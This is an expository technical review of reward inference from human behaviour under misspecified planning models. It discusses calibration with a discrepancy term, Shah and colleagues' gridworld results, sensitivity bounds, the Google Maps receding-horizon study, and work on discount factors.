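Statisticians face the same problem when they fit scientific programs to measurements. Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), proposed a method for estimating a program's unknown inputs while allowing for the possibility that no inputs make it match reality. They tried it on data from a release of radiation at Tomsk in Russia. In a simplified form, their model is

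measurement = program(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise,

where x describes the conditions, θ stands for the unknown inputs, and δ is a discrepancy term. As *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) explains, δ absorbs the systematic differences that remain even with the best inputs. The method estimates θ and δ together. For reward inference, θ would be the reward, the program would be the implemented planner, and δ would be the total error.

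Leaving out the discrepancy can make estimates biased and overconfident. *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022) cites an example by Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan in which this happened to estimates of physical quantities. The same thing happened at the fork, where using an exact planner to interpret a short-sighted person's choices gave odds of 3,700 to 1 after three turns.

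Adding the term creates a different problem, because the discrepancy can be confused with the value of the meal. Suppose the log-odds of a left turn at the fork are 2 − m + δ. A short-sighted person has log-odds of 2, which fits a meal worth 5 with a discrepancy of 5, or a meal worth 0 with no discrepancy. *Variational Calibration of Computer Models* (2018) describes this confusion between inputs and discrepancy as a known problem with Kennedy and O'Hagan's model. According to *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019), every method of this kind must assume something about the form of the discrepancy to estimate the inputs accurately. Here the discrepancy is how people's choices depart from the planner's, so an assumption about its form is another assumption about human irrationality.

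The consequences depend on what the model is for. Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, report that Kennedy and O'Hagan's method can give unreasonable values for the inputs but predicts measurements more reliably. Skalse and Abate draw a similar distinction between two uses of inverse reinforcement learning. A wrong reward may do no harm when the goal is for a machine to imitate an expert, because imitation needs only good predictions. But learning what a person values requires the right reward, which corresponds to the inputs that Kennedy and O'Hagan's method estimates less reliably.

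In some of this work, statisticians replace a slow scientific program with an emulator, a quick statistical approximation fitted to a limited number of runs. Reality, the program and the emulator then correspond to the three policies, those of the person, the declared model and the implemented planner. *Bayesian calibration of a numerical code for prediction* (2018) gives the discrepancy and the emulator's error separate terms and assumes that they are independent of each other and of the measurement error. That assumption would be unsafe for planners. If a modeller declares perfect foresight but runs a planner with a short horizon, and observes a person with the same short horizon, the two errors are equal and opposite.

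### Exact answers to different problems

Another statistical result comes even closer to the claim that a shortcut is a hidden assumption. Approximate Bayesian computation is a method for models that a computer can simulate but whose likelihood is too hard to calculate. The program draws parameter values from the prior, simulates data with them and keeps the values if the simulated data are close to the real data. *Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) gives exact results* (2008) proves that this procedure, in a slightly generalised form, gives "exact inference, but for the wrong model".

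Suppose a clock timed a journey at 30 minutes, and the program keeps every simulation that lasts between 25 and 35 minutes. The result is the exact posterior for someone who believes the clock may be wrong by up to five minutes either way, with every error in that range equally likely. The programmer may have chosen five minutes only to avoid discarding too many simulations. If they have measured the clock's real error, they can use that instead, and the approximation becomes part of an accurate model. They could likewise set a planning horizon to match measurements of how far people look ahead.

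Numerical analysts use backward error analysis to find the problem that an approximate answer solves exactly. If a program returns 1.4 for the square root of 2, the ordinary error is about 0.014. But 1.4 is the exact square root of 1.96, which differs from 2 by 2 per cent. If the programmer knew the original number only to within 2 per cent, they have no reason to want a more accurate square root.

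Applying the method to a planner means finding a reward under which exact planning would give the policy that the shortcut returned. At the fork, the two-step planner behaves exactly as a far-sighted planner would if the meal were worth nothing to the person. If the meal is really worth 5, the backward error is 5, which is far too large to dismiss.

Skalse and Abate prove a result of the same form for the total error. It applies to models, such as the Boltzmann-rational one, in which two rewards predict the same policy only if they rank all policies in the same order. Leaving aside the case where the model is already correct, the inferred reward is certain to be within a distance ε of the true one if and only if the person always behaves exactly as the model predicts for some reward within ε of their own. A planner can therefore differ from the person and still be safe to use if a small change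 in the reward explains the whole difference, which is not the case for a planner that misses the meal.

Economists have met the ambiguity in a model of whole economies. In work published in 1998, Per Krusell and Anthony Smith studied households that have different amounts of wealth and must decide how much to save. To plan perfectly, a household would have to forecast future interest rates and wages, which depend on how wealth is distributed across everyone else. The full distribution is too complicated to compute with, so Krusell and Smith gave the households a simple forecasting rule. In good times it is

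log K′ = a₀ + a₁ log K,

where K is the economy's total capital now and K′ is the total in the next period. In bad times the rule has different coefficients. A set of lecture notes, *Wieland 210C S18 Supplement 2*, offers two interpretations in half a line: "bounded rationality or best linear forecast". On the first, the households themselves use a simple rule. On the second, the rule is the best forecast of its kind, and the economist uses it to approximate households that know everything.

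Both interpretations lead to the same equations and predictions. The choice between them matters little in Krusell and Smith's main example, where the simple rule forecasts capital almost perfectly and a household would gain very little from knowing more. It would matter in an economy where the rule forecast badly. An economist who saw the rule as a computational shortcut would add more details of the wealth distribution to it, while one who saw it as a description of households would keep it and compare it with real households' forecasts.

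## What each error costs when the true goal is known

Researchers rarely know what a real person wants, so they can't check the reward that a program infers from that person's behaviour. In a simulation, they write the reward themselves, generate behaviour from it, and compare the inferred reward with the one they wrote.

### Exact and neural planners on a grid

Shah and colleagues ran an experiment that helps measure both approximation error and misspecification. Each world was a random 14-by-14 grid, with walls on up to half of the squares and rewards or penalties on seven. A simulated person could move in four directions or stay put, and each move had some chance of sending them sideways instead. A program took the person's policy as input and inferred a value for every square. The researchers then planned as well as possible using those values and recorded the true reward the plan earned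 as a percentage of the maximum.

The simulations covered twelve kinds of people. One planned optimally and one had a short planning horizon. Two discounted the future hyperbolically, and one of these foresaw their own temptations and planned around them. An overconfident person underestimated the chance of a move going wrong, and an underconfident person overestimated it. The other six planned in the same ways but with Boltzmann noise added to their choices.

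In most tests, the planner was a neural network that performed ten rounds of approximate value iteration. One version learned to imitate optimal people before inferring any rewards, and another learned to imitate Boltzmann-rational people. Shah and colleagues also tried replacing the network with an exact calculation, but it still used the smoother every-path formula instead of the maximum in value iteration because the program had to follow the slope of the fit.

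| Planner used to infer the reward | Reward earned, optimal person | Reward earned, Boltzmann-rational person |
|---|---|---|
| Exact soft value iteration | 98.1% | 8.7% |
| Network that imitates optimal people | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| Network that imitates Boltzmann-rational people | 73.9% | 90.7% |

Replacing the exact planner with the network that imitates optimal people lowered performance by 10.8 percentage points for the optimal person, but by only 0.2 points for the Boltzmann-rational person, which is within the margin of error. Giving the network the right noise model raised performance by 82 points.

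The results don't include an exact planner with the right noise model for the Boltzmann-rational person, but it could have beaten the matching network by at most 9.3 points, since no plan can earn more than 100 per cent. For this person, the wrong noise model therefore lost almost nine times as many points as the network's approximations could have.

That is close to the worst case for the exact planner. With the same assumption about noise, it earned 92.1 per cent for the noisy underconfident person and 83.4 per cent for the noisy short-sighted one. The harm from a wrong noise model therefore depends on the rest of the person's behaviour, but Shah and colleagues don't explain the pattern.

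### Whether approximation outweighs the gain from learning biases

The experiment mainly tested whether a program could learn a person's biases instead of assuming them. In one method, a network used 7,000 policies with known rewards to learn how the person planned, and the program then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000 policies. The other method used no known rewards. The network started by imitating an optimal planner, and the program then adjusted the network and its estimates of the rewards together.

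Shah and colleagues state in their abstract that the benefit of learning biases "is dwarfed by the loss" from replacing an exact planner with a neural one. Averages calculated from their full results support this only for people who act without noise.

| Planner used to infer the reward | Six people without noise | Six people with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact soft value iteration | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |
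| Network that imitates optimal people | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network that imitates Boltzmann-rational people | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Network that learns from known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Network that learns without known rewards | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |

Without noise, learning from known rewards did no better on average than assuming the person was optimal, and the exact planner beat both by about nine points. With noise, learning from known rewards earned almost twice as much as the exact planner. Across all twelve people, it was ahead of the exact planner by 17.6 points.

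The comparison behind the abstract's claim uses only the optimal person, who has no bias to learn. It is a good measure of the harm from using the network, but it can't show whether that harm exceeds the benefit of learning about people who have biases. A fair comparison would need an exact planner with the right bias and noise for each person.

One figure in that comparison also seems to be wrong. The text gives 86.2 per cent for the method without known rewards, but the full results list that figure for a variant that adjusts the planner and the rewards in turn. The method Shah and colleagues describe adjusts them together and earned 88.5 per cent. Using that figure narrows the gap with the exact planner from 11.9 points to 9.6, which doesn't change the conclusion for the optimal person.

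The scoring also makes some biases look harmless. Shah and colleagues suggest that a program can do well by finding the most rewarding square, since a good plan is to go there and stay. A hyperbolic discounter or an overconfident person who eventually reaches that square shows the program where it is. When the biased people's behaviour had no noise, the exact planner earned 87.5 per cent for the short-sighted person and at least 96 per cent for each of the others. A short-sighted person may never head for the most rewarding square, so even a perfect model of their planning might not recover its value.

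### Whether ten iterations make the network short-sighted

The network's limits may amount to a short planning horizon. *Value Iteration Networks* (2016), which introduced the design, explains that applying the network's central layer K times performs K iterations of value iteration. If each iteration passes values only between neighbouring squares, a reward more than about ten steps away can't affect the plan. In an empty 14 by 14 grid, 38 per cent of pairs of squares are more than ten steps apart, and walls make many routes longer.

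This is an inference from the design, because Shah and colleagues didn't measure how far away a reward could be and still affect their network's output. They added a layer that processes the rewards before planning begins, which could spread information about a reward to nearby squares. Filters that cover more than the neighbouring squares would also carry values further in each iteration.

Their results offer some indirect support. The exact planner beat the network that imitates optimal people by between 9 and 11 points for every person without noise except the short-sighted one, for whom the lead was only 4.7 points. A short-sighted network should suit a short-sighted person better, but the lead could also have shrunk because this person's behaviour revealed less to either planner.

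The network has another fault that could explain its losses. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) criticizes the original design for allowing every action in every state. On a grid with walls, the network may plan a move that the person could not make. This would be an assumption about the person's abilities, and more iterations would not necessarily correct it.

Repeating the experiment with more iterations would help separate the explanations. If short sight is the cause, the losses should shrink most on grids where the best square is far from the person. Researchers have since built much deeper versions of the network, as in *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning* (2024), so the ten-iteration results are weak evidence of how large the losses would be with current neural planners.

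### Good predictions from a wrong goal

Shah and colleagues also moved the walls, kept the rewards in place, and tested how well each program predicted the person's actions. For the optimal person, the exact planner had recovered 98.1 per cent of the possible reward but predicted only 25.7 per cent of the actions. Random guessing among the five actions would get 20 per cent right. Predicting the exact action was hard because several actions were often equally good.

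The most accurate program for this person predicted 72.4 per cent of the actions correctly, but its inferred reward earned only 2.6 per cent. It had adjusted the planner and the rewards together without starting from an imitation of an optimal planner, so it could pair a strange planner with a strange reward that together reproduced the person's behaviour. A modeller who chose the program with the best predictions would have picked one of the worst at recovering the goal.

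Steinhardt and Evans describe how, over a long plan, a program with the wrong account of what a person wants could predict their behaviour better than one with the right account. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on day 100. A program that assumes they enjoy boring work predicts their behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A program that includes the goal could be right every day, but if its model of how the work leads to the goal is slightly wrong, it may be right less often than the first.

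Steinhardt and Evans accept that details of the work might reveal its purpose, for example if a student concentrates on the topics an exam will cover, but they warn against relying on this. In language modelling, researchers expected models with explicit grammatical structure to predict the next word better than models without it, but for a long time the simpler models did better.

Another simulation shows the error building up day by day. Alice has nine days to write a paper. Doing the work lowers her utility by 1, and finishing earns her a reward R that shrinks very slightly with each day of delay. A rational person would do the work on the first day or not at all, but Alice waits until the last day.

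Hyperbolic discounting can produce this delay even if she cares a lot about the paper. Suppose she divides the value of anything t days away by 1 + t, and the paper is worth 2.5 to her on the day after she does the work. Working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25, while working tomorrow looks better, at −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33. She makes the same comparison every day, so she doesn't work until the last day, when tomorrow would be too late.

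One program in the simulation modeled Alice as optimal apart from an unknown amount of noise. After she had waited six days, it gave a very high probability that the paper was worth less to her than the effort it required. When she finally did the work, the program's estimate of R returned almost to where it had started, because only a high level of noise could explain the whole sequence. A second program, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting, never gave a high probability that she didn't care about the paper.

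The harm from the wrong model therefore depends on when a system acts. An assistant that trusted the first program on day seven might remove the paper from Alice's schedule. After day nine, it would only be uncertain about what she wanted.

### The right bias with the wrong strength

Shah and colleagues' network left some doubt about how much a good model of bias could help. *Human irrationality* avoided this problem by calculating both the plans and the posterior almost exactly in small simulated worlds. Twenty of these worlds had ten states and two actions each. Each had three states with unknown rewards that could take four values, giving 64 candidate reward functions.

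The study scored each inference by its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true reward function. Someone who ignored the behaviour and gave all 64 candidates equal probability would have a loss of log 64, or 4.16. A program that became confident in the wrong candidate could do worse, with a loss of 6.9 if it gave the true one a probability of 0.001.

When the program assumed that a systematically biased person was Boltzmann-rational, its average loss could exceed that of the prior. In those cases, the program would have done better to ignore the person. The study calculated the model exactly, so the loss came from this wrong assumption rather than from approximation.

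The comparison may make the Boltzmann model look worse than necessary because the study set the model's noise coefficient at 10. At that setting, an action that is worse by 0.5 is only exp(−5), or about 0.007, times as likely as the better one. If a person repeats such a mistake, their true reward function quickly looks almost impossible under the model. A lower coefficient would make mistakes weaker evidence and might have kept the loss closer to the prior's.

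Still, a program that assumed the right type of bias often did much better than the one that assumed Boltzmann noise, even when it had the strength of the bias wrong. The study doesn't claim that this holds for every bias or strength.

Correct modelling doesn't guarantee a good inference either. A driving simulation used four equally likely settings for how much the driver cared about keeping up speed. The program was given the driver's planning horizon. A second program, which searched for a single best reward function, started from the true one.

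| Driver's planning horizon | Log loss (prior: 1.386) | Similarity of the inferred reward to the true one (maximum 1) | True reward earned by the inferred goal (best drive = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever they wanted, so the behaviour revealed almost nothing about their preferences. When drivers planned fewer steps ahead, those who cared most about speed went off the road to overtake, while the others merged. At seven steps, the second program started from the true reward but ended with a quite different one. Driving based on that reward still earned 86 per cent of the best score in the same scenario, so a test that measured only the quality of the driving would have missed much of the error.

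### Worst cases and average cases

These simulations compare a few wrong models, but they don't show whether a small error in a model of behaviour must lead to a small error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove results on both sides. They measure the difference between the person's policy P and the assumed policy I in a given state by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

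D = Σ P(a) log [P(a) / I(a)],

which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the model gives too little probability to what the person does.

Their negative result applies when actions can vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any assumed model and any set of observed actions, there is a possible person whose policy is as close to the model as we like, in every state and for every reward, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards. In the proof, this person's policy differs from the model only at the exact actions in the data. A narrow spike in probability at one steering angle barely changes the policy as a whole, but it can completely change how probable that angle is under different rewards.

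Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely to exist, since their biases would have to match the observer's data. If the probabilities change smoothly enough as the reward changes, a more reassuring result holds:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average D.

Here D is averaged over the states the person visits, using their true reward. The constant c measures how sharply the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards as the reward changes, and must be positive for both the person and the model.

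At the fork, if the observer allows any value of the meal between 1 and 6, the curvature, P(left) × P(right), is smallest when the meal is worth 6, so c is 0.018. If the meal is really worth 5, a far-sighted person turns left with probability 0.05. If the model predicts 0.08 instead, D is about 0.008, and the formula limits the typical error in the meal's value to about 0.97. If the model overstates the log-odds of a left turn by the same amount for every value of the meal, the estimate will settle at 5.56, an error of 0.56, which is well within the limit.

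The two-step planner doesn't meet the condition. It predicts the same choices whatever the meal is worth, so there is no curvature and c is zero. The result therefore doesn't cover one of the most common shortcuts when the reward lies beyond the horizon.

The corresponding result for short-sightedness, which Hong and colleagues model as a low discount factor, is also weaker than it first appears. They show that D is at most

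2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ₁ − γ₂| / [(1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)],

where γ₁ and γ₂ are the person's discount factor and the model's. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and factors of 0.99 and 0.98, the limit is 400. A model that picked among the four actions at random would never have a D above log 4, or 1.39. To improve on that for a person with a factor of 0.99, a model with a slightly lower factor would have to match it to within about 0.00002.

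The simulations in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* were more encouraging than these limits. In three gridworlds, a person could stop at a nearby reward of 1 or take a longer, more dangerous route to a larger reward of unknown size. The researchers gradually lowered the person's discount factor or estimate of the risk of slipping. As the person's policy moved away from the assumed one, the error in the inferred reward grew steadily, without sudden jumps.

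The researchers also tested human behaviour in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The reward parameter to be inferred was the pad's horizontal position, which they already knew. They recorded ten people playing and trained a program to imitate them. People tended not to allow properly for gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. An observer who assumed near-perfect piloting might conclude that they were aiming for a pad closer to the middle.

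The researchers then mixed the imitation program's policy into the assumed model in increasing proportions. As the mixture came closer to human behaviour, the error in the inferred position fell, and small remaining differences did not appear to cause large errors. This evidence is useful because the goal was known and the mistakes were human. But every step moved the model directly towards the policy that had produced the data. Lengthening a model's planning horizon may not bring it closer to the person's behaviour, because the person may not plan that far ahead.

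### Errors that leave the best plan unchanged

Some differences between a person and the model of them do no harm. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) identifies these differences by two standards. The weaker standard requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true reward. The stronger one requires both rewards to rank all policies in the same order, which matters when a system can't carry out the best policy and must choose among others.

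| Model of the person | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes a best action | None | None, and the ranking may be wrong even without an error |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong noise coefficient only |
| Maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness | No simple description | A wrong weight on the bonus only |

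These results assume unlimited data and a model that could have produced the person's policy under some reward. The result in the middle row extends to any planner that makes the best actions the most likely under every reward, if it can also reproduce every policy that gives each action a nonzero probability. Two such planners may imply very different rates of human error and still lead to the same best policy.

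A short horizon violates this condition. If the meal at the fork is worth 5, the best action is to turn right, but the two-step planner is more likely to turn left. Adjusting its noise coefficient would not help, because the error changes which action it ranks first.

None of the standard models passes even the weaker test if its discount factor or transition probabilities are wrong. In 2023, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct value would still give a reward with similar best policies, but they left the question open. However, their 2024 results showed that the inferred reward can be nearly unrelated to the true one even when the error in the discount factor is tiny.

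Skalse and Abate prove the same for transition probabilities. Suppose the model gives a driver a 10 per cent chance of slipping when crossing an icy square. A program could add a reward of 9,000 for slipping and a penalty of 1,000 for not slipping. These average to zero, so they change none of the model's predictions, and the program can't rule them out. If the real chance is 11 per cent, the same numbers add 100 to the value of crossing the ice. Larger numbers in the same ratio would add more, without limit.

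Skalse and Abate also show that a model is safe against all small errors in behaviour only if very different rewards always produce noticeably different policies. The usual models fail this test, as in the earlier example of two people with weak, opposite preferences.

These findings seem to conflict with Hong and colleagues' finding of steady improvement, partly because the two groups measure reward errors differently. Hong and colleagues use the squared distance between the numbers in the reward function. Skalse and Abate object that this distance can be tiny for two rewards that rank every policy in opposite orders, and huge for two that rank them identically. For example, doubling every reward changes the numbers but not the person's preferences.

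They also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the behaviour best, when usually many fit equally well. A later study, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), analyses this ambiguity together with errors in the model of behaviour. Its results apply to any program that uses the same model, whatever algorithm it uses to search for the reward.

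The number of unknowns probably explains much of the remaining difference. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the program had to find only one number, such as the size of a reward or the position of a landing pad, so it could not add large rewards and penalties that cancelled out in the model but not in reality. In Skalse and Abate's strongest results, the program can choose from nearly every possible reward function.

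Restricting the choice of rewards can therefore make a model safer, but it may also remove what the modeller wanted to learn. Skalse and Abate's 2023 paper gives the example of a person who cares about only one move between two states. With a single reward to pursue, the discount factor doesn't affect which policy is best, so getting it wrong does no harm to the inferred best policy.

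## Why a cheaper planner sometimes predicts people better

Studies of real drivers and pedestrians have found that a planner that does less computation can predict people better than one that does more. There are at least three possible reasons. People may plan in the simpler way themselves. The simpler planner may overfit less, meaning it is less likely to fit chance features of a small dataset. Or the fuller planner may be so hard to train that its poor results reflect the training rather than its assumption about how people plan.

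An approximate planner is a good model of people only if they really plan that way, so the reason it predicts them well matters to anyone who wants to infer their goals.

### Ten steps on Google's road network

The largest study of this kind is *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*. Its road network has about 200 million states, each a road segment, and the actions are turns from one segment to the next. The researchers used 110 million recorded trips for training and 10 million for validation. They compared planners in nine metropolitan areas, including Cairo, Manila and Nottingham, because training on the whole world took 1.4 years of processor time.

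Their algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, works as follows for a given reward function:

1. A standard shortest-path method finds the best route from every segment to the destination. The total reward on that route is the segment's starting value, V₀(s).
2. The program updates the values H times with the every-path formula, V_h(s) = log Σ exp[R(s, a) + V_{h−1}(s′)].
3. The predicted driver makes H noisy choices based on these values and then follows the best route to the destination.
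4. The program compares the predicted trips with the recorded ones, adjusts the reward function and starts again.

At three values of H, the algorithm becomes an older model of behaviour. With H at 0, the driver always takes the best route, as in maximum margin planning. With H at 1, the driver compares the best route after each possible turn and chooses noisily, as in Ramachandran and Amir's model. With H at infinity, the algorithm becomes the maximum-entropy model.

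In the earlier example, one route starts on branch A and two equally good routes start on branch B. If the two routes on B divide five steps later, a planner with H = 10 counts both and predicts that two thirds of drivers take B. If they divide twenty steps later, it counts only one of them and predicts that half of drivers take B.

The table shows the percentage of trips in the nine areas for which the best route under the inferred reward exactly matched the route taken. The simplest reward model is a weighted sum of road features. The largest combines a neural network with a separate adjustment for every road segment.

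| Planner used to infer the reward | Cars, simplest reward model | Cars, largest reward model | Two-wheelers, simplest reward model | Two-wheelers, largest reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best route only (H = 0) | 42.4 | 46.8 | 46.9 | 52.2 |
| One noisy choice (H = 1) | 45.2 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 55.5 |
| Tuned horizon (H = 2, 10 or 100) | 45.5 | 50.3 | 49.4 | 55.6 |
| Every route (H = ∞) | 45.2 | 50.1 | 49.1 | 54.9 |

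The researchers found that a horizon of ten gave the best routes and trained 70 per cent faster than maximum entropy. But the gain in accuracy was small. With the largest reward model, the tuned planner beat the next-best method by 0.23 percentage points for cars and 0.18 for two-wheelers. On 360,000 validation trips, 0.23 points is about 830 extra matches.

If the planners were equally accurate, a gap at least that large would arise by chance with probability 0.051 for cars and 0.122 for two-wheelers. Researchers usually require a probability below 0.05, but the Google Maps study sets its threshold at 0.122, so both results count as significant. The study justifies this threshold on the grounds that the test is conservative, because all the planners were tested on the same trips. On a second measure, overlap between the predicted and actual routes, the tuned planner had no significant advantage.

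A method with a tuned horizon should also rarely lose to either rival, because it can approximate both and keep the best result. A horizon of 2 is close to Ramachandran and Amir's model, and a horizon of 100 is close to maximum entropy because it is about as long as the average car trip. The 0.74-point lead over maximum entropy for two-wheelers is harder to dismiss, although most of it comes from a single noisy choice.

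### What the ten steps measure

The planner with H set to 10 finds the best route all the way to the destination. Its horizon limits how far ahead it counts alternative routes, whereas MacGlashan and Littman's planner gives no value to anything beyond its horizon. The result is therefore evidence about the noise in drivers' choices, and does not suggest that drivers ignore what lies more than ten segments away.

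The researchers always scored the single best route under the inferred reward, whichever planner the program had used to infer it. A horizon of ten therefore helped the program learn a reward that worked well with a different planner. The researchers compared the planners' own predictions using log loss on people's actions rather than on reward functions. The tuned planner also did best on nearly all of these comparisons, although it only narrowly beat maximum entropy (2.881 to 2.889) for cars with the largest reward model.

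The researchers hypothesize that the ten-step planner did better because it describes people more accurately, as they may consider every route nearby and approximate beyond that. An average car trip covers 9.7 kilometres and about 100 segments, so ten segments are roughly a kilometre, or 80 seconds of driving. The distance may be somewhat longer because the researchers merged segments that had only one way out. It seems plausible that drivers know the alternatives within a kilometre or so better than those further away.

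The recordings allow another explanation, however. All the trips come from people using the app's navigation, which typically finds a new best route when a driver makes an unexpected turn. Noisy choices followed by a best route could therefore describe the driver and the app together, even if the driver planned nothing. The researchers also removed trips that contained loops. This would have put maximum entropy at a disadvantage, because it gives some probability to routes with loops of any length.

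Overfitting is a less convincing explanation here. The largest reward model could easily overfit, since it has 360 million parameters, more than the number of training trips. But the simplest reward model has only about 3,900 parameters, and with it the tuned planner beat maximum entropy by 0.31 points for cars, slightly more than with the largest model.

Maximum entropy had trouble in training, as noted earlier. Suppose every junction offers two ways on, each with a reward of −c. Each extra step doubles the number of routes and multiplies each route's weight by exp(−c), so the combined weight of all routes of a given length changes by a factor of 2 exp(−c) per step. If c is above log 2, about 0.69, longer routes add less and less, and the total over all lengths is finite. Below that, the total is infinite and the model cannot predict that the driver will ever arrive. The Google Maps study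 proves a general version of this result, in which the largest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the road network replaces 2 exp(−c).

As the estimated rewards approached this limit, the training loss jumped. The researchers controlled the problem by carefully choosing starting values, learning rates and stopping rules, which may have kept maximum entropy from reaching its best result. A horizon of 100 avoids infinite totals because it is finite. A horizon of ten still gave the best routes, so infinite totals probably don't explain the whole difference. But near the limit, 100 steps are enough to make the total enormous, so training with that horizon could still be difficult.

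### Why a short horizon can win when the person is optimal

Xu and colleagues simulated an expert that planned optimally, with a discount factor γ₀ of 0.99, and always took the same action in the same state. A planner that used less computation therefore could not be a more accurate description of how the expert planned. An observer saw only some of the expert's choices, then used a lower discount factor, γ, both to infer the reward and to plan with it. This often matched the expert better than using the true factor did.

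Their explanation is that a far-sighted planner can produce more kinds of behaviour than a short-sighted one. A distant reward can affect its choices in many states at once, so a few observations may fit many different arrangements of rewards. The program may pick one that fits by chance and then predict badly in states where the expert wasn't observed, which is less likely with a short-sighted planner.

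Their main theorem divides the loss into two parts. Let R be the largest possible reward, S the number of states, N the number of observed choices, and K the number of different policies that the planner could produce with the factor γ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the value lost by following the observer's policy instead of the expert's is at most

[2R / (1 − γ)²] × √[log(SK / 2δ) / 2N] + R(γ₀ − γ) / [(1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)].

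The first part represents overfitting. It shrinks as the observer sees more choices. It grows as γ rises, because 1 − γ falls and K increases. The second part is the error from planning with too low a γ, and it reaches zero when γ equals γ₀. The best γ may therefore lie between 0 and γ₀.

The limit is very loose, which becomes clear when the second part is written as R/(1 − γ₀) − R/(1 − γ). With γ₀ at 0.99 and R at 1, no policy can lose more than 100, because the best possible total is 100 and the worst is 0. At γ = 0.9, the second part alone is 90. The theorem adds nothing to the obvious limit of 100 unless

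N > 2 log(SK / 2δ) / (1 − γ)².

For a grid of 100 squares, with δ = 0.05 and K at its minimum of 1, this requires about 1,400 observations at γ = 0.9. Even with 10,000 observations and the best choice of γ, the theorem guarantees only that the loss is below about 93. This is a serious weakness in a theorem meant to explain what happens when data are scarce.

The treatment of overfitting has another problem. Xu and colleagues state that K is 1 when γ is zero, provided that each reward function has a single best immediate action in every state. But if there is one state with two actions, one reward function can favour the first action and another the second. Both meet the condition, so the planner can produce two policies. K is 1 only if every candidate reward function favours the same immediate action in each state. Otherwise even a one-step planner can produce any fixed choice of actions,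 as in the earlier example with unrestricted rewards.

The other problem is how the proof measures the observer's mistakes. It counts actions that the observer attributes to the expert but that the expert would not take, and shows that the average error is zero. This kind of error cannot be negative, so it must be zero every time. This is because an expert who always takes the same action in a state never gives the observer a wrong one to copy. The observer has difficulty in states where they have not seen the expert, which the first part of the formula does not measure.

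The experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem. They covered four kinds of task, with ten random environments for each. Two were grids with a few rewarded squares, 4 out of 100 in one and 6 out of 225 in the other. In the other two, the reward depended on nearby objects, through a weighted sum in one and a more complicated rule in the other. Xu and colleagues ran two inference methods, one based on linear programming and one on maximum entropy, and counted the states in which the observer's policy differed from the expert's.

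With limited data, the number of errors generally fell as γ rose from zero, then climbed sharply as γ approached the true value. The best γ was below 0.99 for every task, method and amount of data. It was high with the fewest observations, fell as their number increased and then rose again. The theorem's formula doesn't predict this initial fall. Xu and colleagues suggest that with very little data, the observer gains more from extending the expert's choices to neighbouring states than from avoiding overfitting.

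With plenty of data, the linear programming method made few errors even at a low γ, because it could copy the expert's action in each state. The maximum-entropy method couldn't do this because its reward was restricted to a weighted sum of each state's features. A short horizon therefore simplifies the model only if the reward function can't compensate for it.

Xu and colleagues recommend choosing the discount factor by cross-validation. The observer infers rewards from 80 per cent of the recorded choices, using 20 different factors, and keeps the factor that best predicts the other 20 per cent. This worked almost as well as choosing with full knowledge of the expert's policy. But a factor chosen for its predictions does not measure how far ahead someone looks. The selected factor was below the expert's 0.99, so a psychologist who relied on it would have wrongly concluded that the expert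 looked less far ahead.

More data would help separate the explanations, since a benefit that comes only from avoiding overfitting should shrink as the record grows. But the test is not decisive. The lower factors kept a small advantage in these experiments even when the observer had more recorded choices than there were states.

### Foresight that varies with the situation

Kim and colleagues studied human planning more directly. In one simulator, 52 people crossed roads on foot within a 30-second limit. In another, 47 people drove along a three-lane road and tried to overtake every other car. The standard method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, trains a planner and a second program against each other. The second program learns to distinguish the planner's actions from the person's, and its output provides the reward. The planner learns to earn that reward, which makes its actions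 harder to distinguish from the person's.

The method trains four planners that add up reward over different numbers of steps, instead of one planner with no cutoff. Another program, called a router, sets the weight of each planner based on the current situation. The table gives results for episodes that were not used in training. Accuracy is the share of actions that the model ranked as most probable, and a lower log loss is better.

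| Model | Pedestrians: accuracy | Pedestrians: log loss | Drivers: accuracy | Drivers: log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method, no cutoff | 0.549 | 15.67 | 0.629 | 4.42 |
| One fixed depth | 0.610 | 2.11 | 0.654 | 2.68 |
| Mixture of depths, fixed for each episode | 0.617 | 1.66 | 0.675 | 1.74 |
| Mixture that changes with the situation | 0.647 | 1.58 | 0.718 | 1.51 |
| Direct imitation, no reward | 0.689 | 0.95 | 0.794 | 0.62 |

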